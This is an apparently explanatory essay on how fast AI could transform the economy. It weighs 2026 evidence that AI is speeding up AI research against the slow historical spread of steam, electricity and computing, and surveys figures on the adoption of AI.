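| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, which Davidson and colleagues estimate is about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At the low end of the range, the software loop would stall almost immediately, while at the high end all ten doublings together would take two and a half times as long as the first. Davidson and colleagues give the loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, which seems reasonable given how wide the estimates are.

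Their case is stronger for hardware. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold, or twenty doublings. Computing power therefore doubled nearly five times for each doubling of investment. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. The argument for chip production is the simplest, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. All these probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

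The weakest step in the software argument is the second relation. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to run AI assistants, and a million AI researchers who share one laboratory's chips would spend much of their time in a queue. In one model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45},$$

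where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is the compute for experiments. A hundredfold increase in labour with no extra chips then speeds up progress only about 13 times. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 refers to doubling the thinking alone, so it should already include a penalty for this, but nobody has run a laboratory with a hundred times the researchers and the same chips.

Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. If much of the past gain in efficiency came from such algorithms, it depended on companies buying more chips every year, and a loop with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growing scale to inflate the figures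 much. He calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

By 2026 people could draw on data as well as theory when arguing about the software loop. In the second quarter, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company put the figure at over 45 times for the third quarter and said its model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, according to Infobae's report on an October securities filing. It's hard to believe that the engineers became five times as productive within three months. Anthropic had already warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

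A better measure is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is accurate, 26% isn't enough to double the speed of research. If that share of the work took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain must come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

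Models can handle longer jobs than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly software, and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

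Invention may be harder to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The experiment covered only one technique, but it tested the step that the software loop most depends on.

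The most direct evidence on the whole loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. The scores of Anthropic's models on an index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

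*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the figure of two is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. If growth in training compute and software normally contribute equally to progress, doubling the total while compute grows at its old rate requires software to improve three times as fast. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, tripling it with no extra compute for experiments takes nine times the labour. After allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, though people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

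Tadepalli disputes the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and counting those chips brings AI's share below half. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration. Compute for experiments, however, is a separate input. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since faster researchers may be why the company bought the chips. It matters for future progress because, if each round of AI speeding up AI research needs new chips, the chip supply limits the pace.

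A rival explanation involves no loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best scores on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, at about the time companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continues into late 2026, that this was mainly OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, and then sped up by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of reinforcement learning later.

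That could well explain part of METR's result, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. But it can't explain a second acceleration, at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Bigger training runs could also make it fall faster, so the acceleration doesn't prove that AI caused it.

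Until recently, Google DeepMind's evidence pointed the other way. In October the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term there covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help in these ways without speeding up progress if new ideas were also getting harder to find. Until DeepMind publishes newer measurements, the October finding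 deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's remark in an interview.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. This makes a software loop more plausible, because capabilities can rise a long way without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding the algorithms takes many experiments.

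Together, these measurements make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research at some companies, probably by less than a factor of two overall. They don't yet show an accelerating feedback loop. A one-off doubling of speed and the start of a runaway process would look much the same after a year.

### The industrial explosion

The software and chip technology loops involve only mental work. Davidson and Hadshar describe a three-stage "industrial explosion" that could follow if capable AI moved on to physical production. They call their study a rough research note.

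In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras and microphones, gives each worker advice and plans whole factories. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. The manual workforce might also double if office workers whose jobs AI has taken over move into it. Multiplied together, these gains give a twelvefold rise in physical output, which Davidson and Hadshar round to tenfold.

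This estimate seems too high. Some of the best firms do well because they hire the best workers, so multiplying the two factors counts part of the gain twice. In most of the world, manual workers already outnumber office workers, so moving every office worker into manual work wouldn't double the manual workforce. Good advice also can't increase the capacity of a cement kiln.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long their number would take to double:

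- **From factories.** In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four, giving a year or less.
- **From wages.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do work worth about $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to build, it pays for itself in five months. New factories are expensive to build in a hurry, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and free planning by AI brings it back to about one.

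Both methods give an estimate of one year, but only after large adjustments that rest on judgement, and elsewhere the same note gives "a few years". The first method also leaves out a lot of capital. The $5.4 trillion excludes the equipment of the mines and power companies that supply factories with ore, fuel and electricity. A self-reproducing industry would have to double that equipment too.

Existing car factories could help start robot production. American car plants switched to making aircraft in the Second World War, and 80,000 Hours suggests that today's plants, which make about 90 million cars a year, might produce between 100 million and a billion robots. After that, costs should fall as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

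The third stage is much more speculative. Machines on the scale of atoms would build almost anything that physics allows, and they might double in number in days or weeks. The evidence for such speeds comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double within days and rat populations in about six weeks. But these animals can't produce industrial equipment such as chip factories, and nobody has built a machine that comes close to doubling as fast.

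Most critics focus on materials and energy. Demand that doubles every year would soon outrun the supply of copper, and a new mine often takes more than a decade to open. A solar panel needs about a year to generate the energy used to make another, so an industry that ran on today's panels couldn't double much faster than that. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or got better at mining. That is a fair account of the past, but those economies doubled over decades and had time to adjust. Davidson and Hadshar concede that one slow-improving type of equipment could hold up everything else, as the lack of wrought iron once did. Other critics think the estimates are too cautious, since a superintelligent designer might do better than evolution.

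### Where the bottleneck is now

Compute is probably the scarcest input for now. More of it would let companies train larger models, run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

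The supply of chips is growing fast, though not quite as fast as the leading companies' use of them. If the number of AI chips doubles each year and each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, total computing capacity grows roughly 2.8-fold a year. The leading companies have been growing theirs three- or fourfold a year, presumably by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for ever.

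Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but it is hard to get enough power to one place at short notice. They used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025), which projected that this would more than double by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024) found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to the start of operation. Some companies use other sources of power rather than wait for the grid. When xAI built a large data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, it brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough power in time. China, by contrast, has ample electricity but too few advanced chips.

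This mixture of speeds is the biggest difference from coal and steam. Steam engines took about 120 years to cut their coal use per unit of work fifteenfold. Algorithms that become three times as efficient every year would achieve the same saving in two and a half years. A mill owner who wanted a better engine had to buy one, and an engineering works had to build it, whereas an AI company can copy a better algorithm to all its data centres within hours. But fabs, power stations and transmission lines still have to be built one at a time, on schedules similar to those of Victorian railways.

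This leads to a scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Further progress then has to come from chips and factories, and it starts at something closer to their pace.

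## Why steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity

A technology can improve quickly for years before it makes much difference to the wider economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. Output per hour in American business grew by about 3% a year from 1950 to 1972. Between 1988 and 1996, as computers spread through offices and factories, it grew by only 0.8% a year.

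These figures come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). It also lists three explanations that economists had offered: the statistics might have missed the gains, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might take decades because workplaces, skills and laws had to change first. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, held the third view. In *Computer and Dynamo* he supported it with an earlier case, the slow spread of electric power through American factories.

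### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A typical factory of 1880 had one steam engine or waterwheel. It turned steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, the whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and moving the shafts and belts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and a broken shaft could stop the entire factory.

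Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. Most early users put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but little changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some owners split up the system, giving each group of machines a short shaft with its own motor. Engineers called this group drive. One department could then stop while the others worked. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

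The large gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. A factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive, because each motor had to be big enough for its machine's heaviest load, and the equipment usually cost more. But owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could travel where the belts had been. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. The Government Printing Office added forty presses without adding floor space.

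In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electricity often raised factory output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. His figures came from manufacturers keen enough on electricity to discuss it at engineering meetings, so the average gain was probably smaller, but it could still have been many times the saving on coal.

Devine's data for American manufacturing, with both kinds of productivity set to 100 in 1899, show how late the gains arrived:

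| Year | Electric share of power for driving machines | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling since at least 1879, also began to rise. These changes came almost forty years after Edison opened his New York power station.

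*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes much of the delay to the old factories. Plants that drove their machines from shared shafts still worked, and replacing them early was seldom profitable. Many owners switched to unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, only when they put up a new building. The investment boom of the 1920s gave them the chance to do so.

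Suppliers had to change their products too. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan was still calling for makers to redesign them completely around the motor. Cheap electricity was also slow to arrive. In 1909 factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity and generated the rest themselves. By 1919 they bought the power for 57%, because utilities with bigger stations and wider networks had lowered the price.

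David and Wright attribute the faster productivity growth to expensive labour as well as electricity. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and new laws then kept it low. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. That suggests a common cause, but the cause could have been expensive labour, which also affected every industry. Better evidence for electricity is that output per unit of capital tended to rise more in industries that electrified more. High wages alone would have led firms to buy more machines per worker, which normally lowers output per machine.

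### What steam, electricity and computing each added

Economists estimate a technology's effect on productivity with growth accounting. In simplified form, its contribution to the yearly growth of output per worker or per hour is

$$s\,g_K + w\,g_A.$$

Here $s$ is the share of national income that the equipment earns, and $g_K$ is the growth in equipment per worker. The second term covers improvements in supplying the technology, where $g_A$ is how fast its producers become more efficient and $w$ is the size of their industry relative to the economy.

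The formula shows how an invention can spread quickly yet hardly affect national growth. Crafts estimates that steam engines accounted for only 0.4% of British income between 1800 and 1830. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, so the first term was 0.004 × 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points. Steam power for mills got no cheaper in those years, so Crafts set the second term to zero.

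Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, bring together estimates for three technologies:

| Technology | Period | Contribution to productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
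| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

The figures for steam include railways. In an earlier, more detailed breakdown, Crafts found that steam added 0.20 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1830–50 and 0.38 in 1850–70, and that railways accounted for more than two-thirds of steam's contribution. The largest effect therefore began about eighty years after Watt's patent. Steam accounted for only about a quarter of the growth in British output per worker between 1830 and 1860, which was about 1.1% a year.

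Electricity has two figures for the 1920s because the higher one includes spillovers, mainly the gains from redesigning factories. Crafts and Woltjer estimate these spillovers from a statistical link, across industries, between the growth of electric motors and the acceleration of productivity. The estimate for spillovers, which matter most to Devine and David, is therefore the least certain.

Computing added more to annual productivity growth in 1974–95, the period that puzzled Solow, than steam or electricity did at their peaks. Crafts suggests that the real paradox is that people expected so much of computers so early. Overall growth was slow because its other sources were weak. By Crafts's figures, output per hour in American business grew by 1.36% a year in 1974–90, and computing supplied half of that.

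The comparison slightly favours computing, because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but not steam engine prices. Crafts roughly estimates the effect at less than 0.2 percentage points a year. A bigger limitation is that growth accounting can't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, since companies would have spent the money on something else.

The productivity surge David expected from computing came between 1995 and 2004 and then faded, much as electricity's had after the 1920s. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in timing. Computing's surge began 24 years after the first commercial microprocessor, while electricity's began almost forty years after Edison's power station opened.

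### Why makers and users wait for each other

Owners delayed because of their old factories, but suppliers were also slow to offer them better motors and machines. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg offer a general explanation in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to redesign lathes, and redesigned lathes enlarge the market for motors. But motor makers and lathe makers don't get paid for the benefit they bring each other. If they only buy from and sell to each other, both innovate "too little, too late".

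Firms can invest too little in improving a technology because some of the gains go to its users. Suppose a better motor would cost 6 to develop and would add 4 to its maker's profits and 5 to its users' profits. The total gain of 9 exceeds the cost, but the maker would lose 2, so nobody develops the motor.

Delay can occur even when both sides would profit. Suppose that motor makers and lathe makers can each invest 6. If both do, each earns 8. If only one does, it earns nothing. After subtracting the cost, the outcomes are:

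| | Lathe makers invest | Lathe makers wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Motor makers invest** | each gains 2 | motor makers lose 6, lathe makers get 0 |
| **Motor makers wait** | motor makers get 0, lathe makers lose 6 | both get 0 |

If the other side invests, investing brings 2 and waiting brings 0. If the other side waits, investing loses 6 and waiting loses nothing. The outcome is therefore stable when both sides invest and when both wait, because neither side can do better by changing course alone.

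A motor maker who thinks the lathe makers will invest with probability $p$ expects $8p-6$ from investing, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%. Investing is harder to justify when the return depends on more parties. If it pays off only when three other industries also invest, and each independently has a 90% chance of investing, the chance that all three will is 73%, just below the threshold. This is one way to understand Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's point that progress slows when each side struggles to forecast what the other will develop.

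One solution is for one side to pay part of the other's cost. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering for free. In the numerical example, a supplier that took over 1.5 of its customer's cost would still gain 0.5 if both invested, and the customer would need to be only about 56% confident. Another solution is for one company to both make and use the equipment, as General Electric did at Schenectady.

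AI companies are in that position when they use their own models to write software. They gain as both developers and users of the models, which may be one reason why AI has changed programming faster than most other office work. A hospital is more like the lathe makers. It has to guess what the next models will be able to do before it reorganises its wards, and the model's developer has to guess whether hospitals will reorganise.

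The model explains well why people might wait, but it does not determine how long they wait. The forty-year figure comes from the history of American factories.

### The productivity J-curve

Even after users start to reorganise, productivity statistics can be misleading for several years. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that much of the spending on a new technology goes on things that statisticians rarely count as investment, such as new procedures, staff training and changes to the business. Statisticians therefore record the cost immediately but not the asset it creates.

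Suppose a company has 100 workers, who each make goods worth 1 a year. In years 2 and 3, it takes ten of them off production to redesign the business around new software. Their redesign work is worth 10 a year, the same as the goods they would have made. In year 4 they return to production, and the redesigned business makes goods worth 115.

| Year | Output in the statistics | Uncounted investment | True output |
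|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, although the true gain is 15%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Some distortion remains in year 4 if the statisticians also try to allow for capital. The company has built an asset worth 20. If it earns a normal return of 10%, 2 of the extra 15 is a return on investment, but the statisticians attribute all 15 to greater efficiency.

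Nobody records these investments directly, so economists estimate their size from indirect evidence, such as the stock market value of companies that use a lot of software. Using this method to adjust for investments related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity, measured against both labour and capital, was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. An earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), estimated that it was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004.

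So the gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Computing's contribution in Crafts and Woltjer's table fell by almost 0.9 points after 2004, so the correction accounts for at most about a third of the fall. It would explain even less if it also raised growth before 2004, which seems likely because the gap was already large. Productivity growth also slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to Syverson's (2022) slides, also called *The Productivity J-Curve*. The J-curve is probably real, but uncounted investment is not the main reason for slow growth.

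The J-curve is also easy to misuse, because productivity figures would be disappointing both early in a J-curve and if the technology weren't much use. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the effect of AI on measured productivity was small but growing. Companies have since spent far more on AI, so the distortion is probably larger now, but only later output can show whether the spending created anything of value.

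### Doubts about the concept

The American economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the idea of a general-purpose technology explains anything. One problem is that economists usually apply the label after a technology has transformed the economy, so it is circular to say that the economy changed because a general-purpose technology arrived.

The definition is also loose enough to include many inventions. Richard Lipsey and two colleagues used a similar one, and their list includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers, the internet and even the factory system. David and Wright, who support the concept, worry that history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. They would rather treat smaller advances as contributing to a few large ones. On their account, Ford's assembly line and automated handling of materials both contributed to electrification, although neither strictly depended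 on it.

Many versions of general purpose technology theory predict a productivity bonus as such a technology spreads. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) challenges this most directly, using data on electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Ristuccia and Solomou found no general bonus, which is a problem for the theory because electricity is its standard example.

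David and Wright's earlier comparison of the United States and Britain contains a possible reply. By the late 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Growth in their productivity, measured against capital as well as labour, had also risen, from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37. But in American manufacturing it was more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the difference to factors that complemented electrification. American firms had long experience of paying high wages and organising work accordingly, and they could hire from a growing number of high-school graduates. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and little was replacing them.

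That is plausible, and it fits Devine's account of the factories. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because wherever electricity brought no bonus, a defender can probably find a missing complement. The reply would be stronger if defenders named the necessary complements in advance and then predicted which countries would do well.

Crafts and Woltjer accept that steam, electricity and computing had large effects after a delay, but they reject a history of growth built around one dominant technology after another. Between 1899 and 1941, the efficiency of American electric utilities grew by 5% a year, faster than that of any other American industry, but this directly accounted for only about 5% of the efficiency gain in the whole economy. Most growth came from other sources, even after counting electricity's spillovers to other industries.

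So the concept helps explain why the gains from some inventions come late and appear mainly in the industries that use them, but it has much less support as a theory of why whole economies speed up and slow down.

### Does AI meet the definition?

Manuel Trajtenberg, who helped to introduce the concept, applied it to AI in *AI as the next GPT* (2018). Calvino and his co-authors tentatively agreed in their OECD study. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021) instead proposes treating AI as a "large technical system", a term historians of technology use for things like power grids. The label affects what one expects, because a factory could benefit from buying a single motor, whereas a grid is of little use until most of its parts are in place.

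The hardest part of the definition to test is whether AI leads other industries to invent things around it. New companies are one early sign, since they can design their work around a technology from the start, as new factories did with unit drive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, find that by 1998, American firms founded since 1978, while computers were spreading, employed 42% of workers. They also cite studies in which the number of new businesses rose by 10 to 20% in industries where AI can do much of a founder's work.

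Esposito and Zhang compared American industries up to early 2026 and found no link between exposure to AI and the number of jobs that firms created or cut. Their model predicts this result for a technology that spreads over several years, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

If AI does follow steam and electricity, the delay will probably be shorter. *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (University of Sussex, 2021) reports that Crafts expected this, partly because countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets. A company also doesn't have to scrap a building to use AI, because AI runs in someone else's data centre and reaches workers through computers they already have. AI can even help with its own adoption by writing some of the software that connects it to a company's records.

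Companies still have to decide which jobs to combine, who checks the results and who answers for mistakes. An insurer that gives every clerk an AI assistant but keeps its old procedures is in much the same position as the mill at Taftville. David and Wright warned against taking the comparison further and predicting dates from the earlier curve. In the late 1980s computers had spread about as far through the American economy as electricity had through its factories around 1900. David and Wright thought the resemblance could easily be a coincidence, and that the pace of later adoption would depend on decisions companies and governments had yet to make.

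## Whether AI is being adopted faster than earlier technologies

One technology's adoption curve is a poor guide to another's, but two studies of many technologies find that countries have adopted newer ones faster than older ones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years.

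By this measure, AI has spread very fast. ChatGPT was available in most countries as soon as OpenAI launched it in November 2022. Even if we count from 2017, when researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models, the lag was only about five years.

But these lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, not how much people then use it. If we plot telephone use over time, the curves for different countries have roughly the same shape, but some start later and some stay lower. In simplified form,

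$$y_c(t)=b_c+f(t-d_c).$$

Here $y_c(t)$ is how much country $c$ uses the technology in year $t$, and $f$ is the curve that all countries share. The delay $d_c$ shifts the curve sideways, and the intensity of use $b_c$ shifts it up or down. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates both for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries' delays came closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity of use widened. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's study, developing countries use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

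AI has already reached most of the world with little delay, so the open question is how much people use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that much the same countries lead in one technology after another. For a typical technology, the gap between countries' levels of use shrank by about 4% a year, which would halve it in about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. They also found that the S-shaped adoption curve no longer fits when adoption is measured by how much people use a technology. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of AI's effects that extend a curve of user numbers.

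### Trying AI, using it and reorganising around it

Headlines about AI adoption mix up people who have tried a tool, people who use it for much of their work, and organisations that have rebuilt their work around it.

A very large number of people have at least tried AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Many people use both, so adding the figures would count them twice. Someone who asks for one recipe a week also counts as much as a programmer who directs agents all day. Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's personal agent, Muse, in a month and a half, CNA reported, but some of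 those accounts may not be used.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares generative AI with the personal computer and the internet at the same age. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, almost 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it became a mass-market product, and the personal computer had reached about 20% after three years. At work, however, AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer, and 9% of workers used AI every working day. The comparison also favours AI because a personal computer in the early 1980s cost thousands of dollars in today's money, while ChatGPT has a free version.

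AI adoption looks more modest when measured by hours of use. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted that 40% of American adults used AI, but in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both figures are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the calculation assumes that AI saves a quarter of each hour in which people use it.

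Surveys of businesses produce widely different estimates of AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note, used Census Bureau data to estimate that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. According to Gowder's summary of the note, more than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey from almost the same time, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Researchers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia asked nearly 6,000 executives the same questions.

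Firm size probably explains part of the gap. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) shows that larger American firms generally use AI more, and most firms are small. Suppose 80 firms have ten workers each and 10% of them use AI, while 20 firms have a hundred workers each and half of them use it. Then 18% of the firms use AI, but those firms employ 39% of the workers. A survey that reaches mainly larger employers will therefore report a much higher figure. The wording of the question matters too, since the Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau also changed its method in late 2025, so a graph that spans the change can show a jump that didn't happen.

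*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption was still growing rapidly in 2026, but that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. Most of its analysis dates from June, so it does not cover the models and agents released that autumn. In another survey of American executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives said that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting.

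Most evidence of whole organisations being rebuilt around AI comes from the companies that develop it, where engineers increasingly direct and review AI's work. These companies are not representative of the wider economy, because they know the technology better than anyone and software is what AI does best.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known argument for slow change in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they meant that AI would change society gradually, over decades, and that people would stay in control of it. The title misleads some readers, but Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they never claimed AI was boring or unimportant, and that they compared it with electricity, the car and the internet.

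They separate three stages that move at different speeds. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal work. Creating a better language model is invention. Using the model to build a better legal research tool is innovation. Persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion, which also requires new procedures, rules and habits. According to the essay, most progress in AI so far has been invention.

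Different factors limit the speed of each stage. People need time to learn what a tool is good for. Organisations need longer to change how they work, as Narayanan illustrates with the electrification of factories. Safety rules and legal liability slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where a mistake can be disastrous, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is appropriate.

Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI has already learned what it could from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on real roads. If so, developers can't get far ahead of their users, because they need the experience that users provide. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario also published in April 2025, in which a company develops superintelligence in its laboratory, relatively isolated from the rest of the economy.

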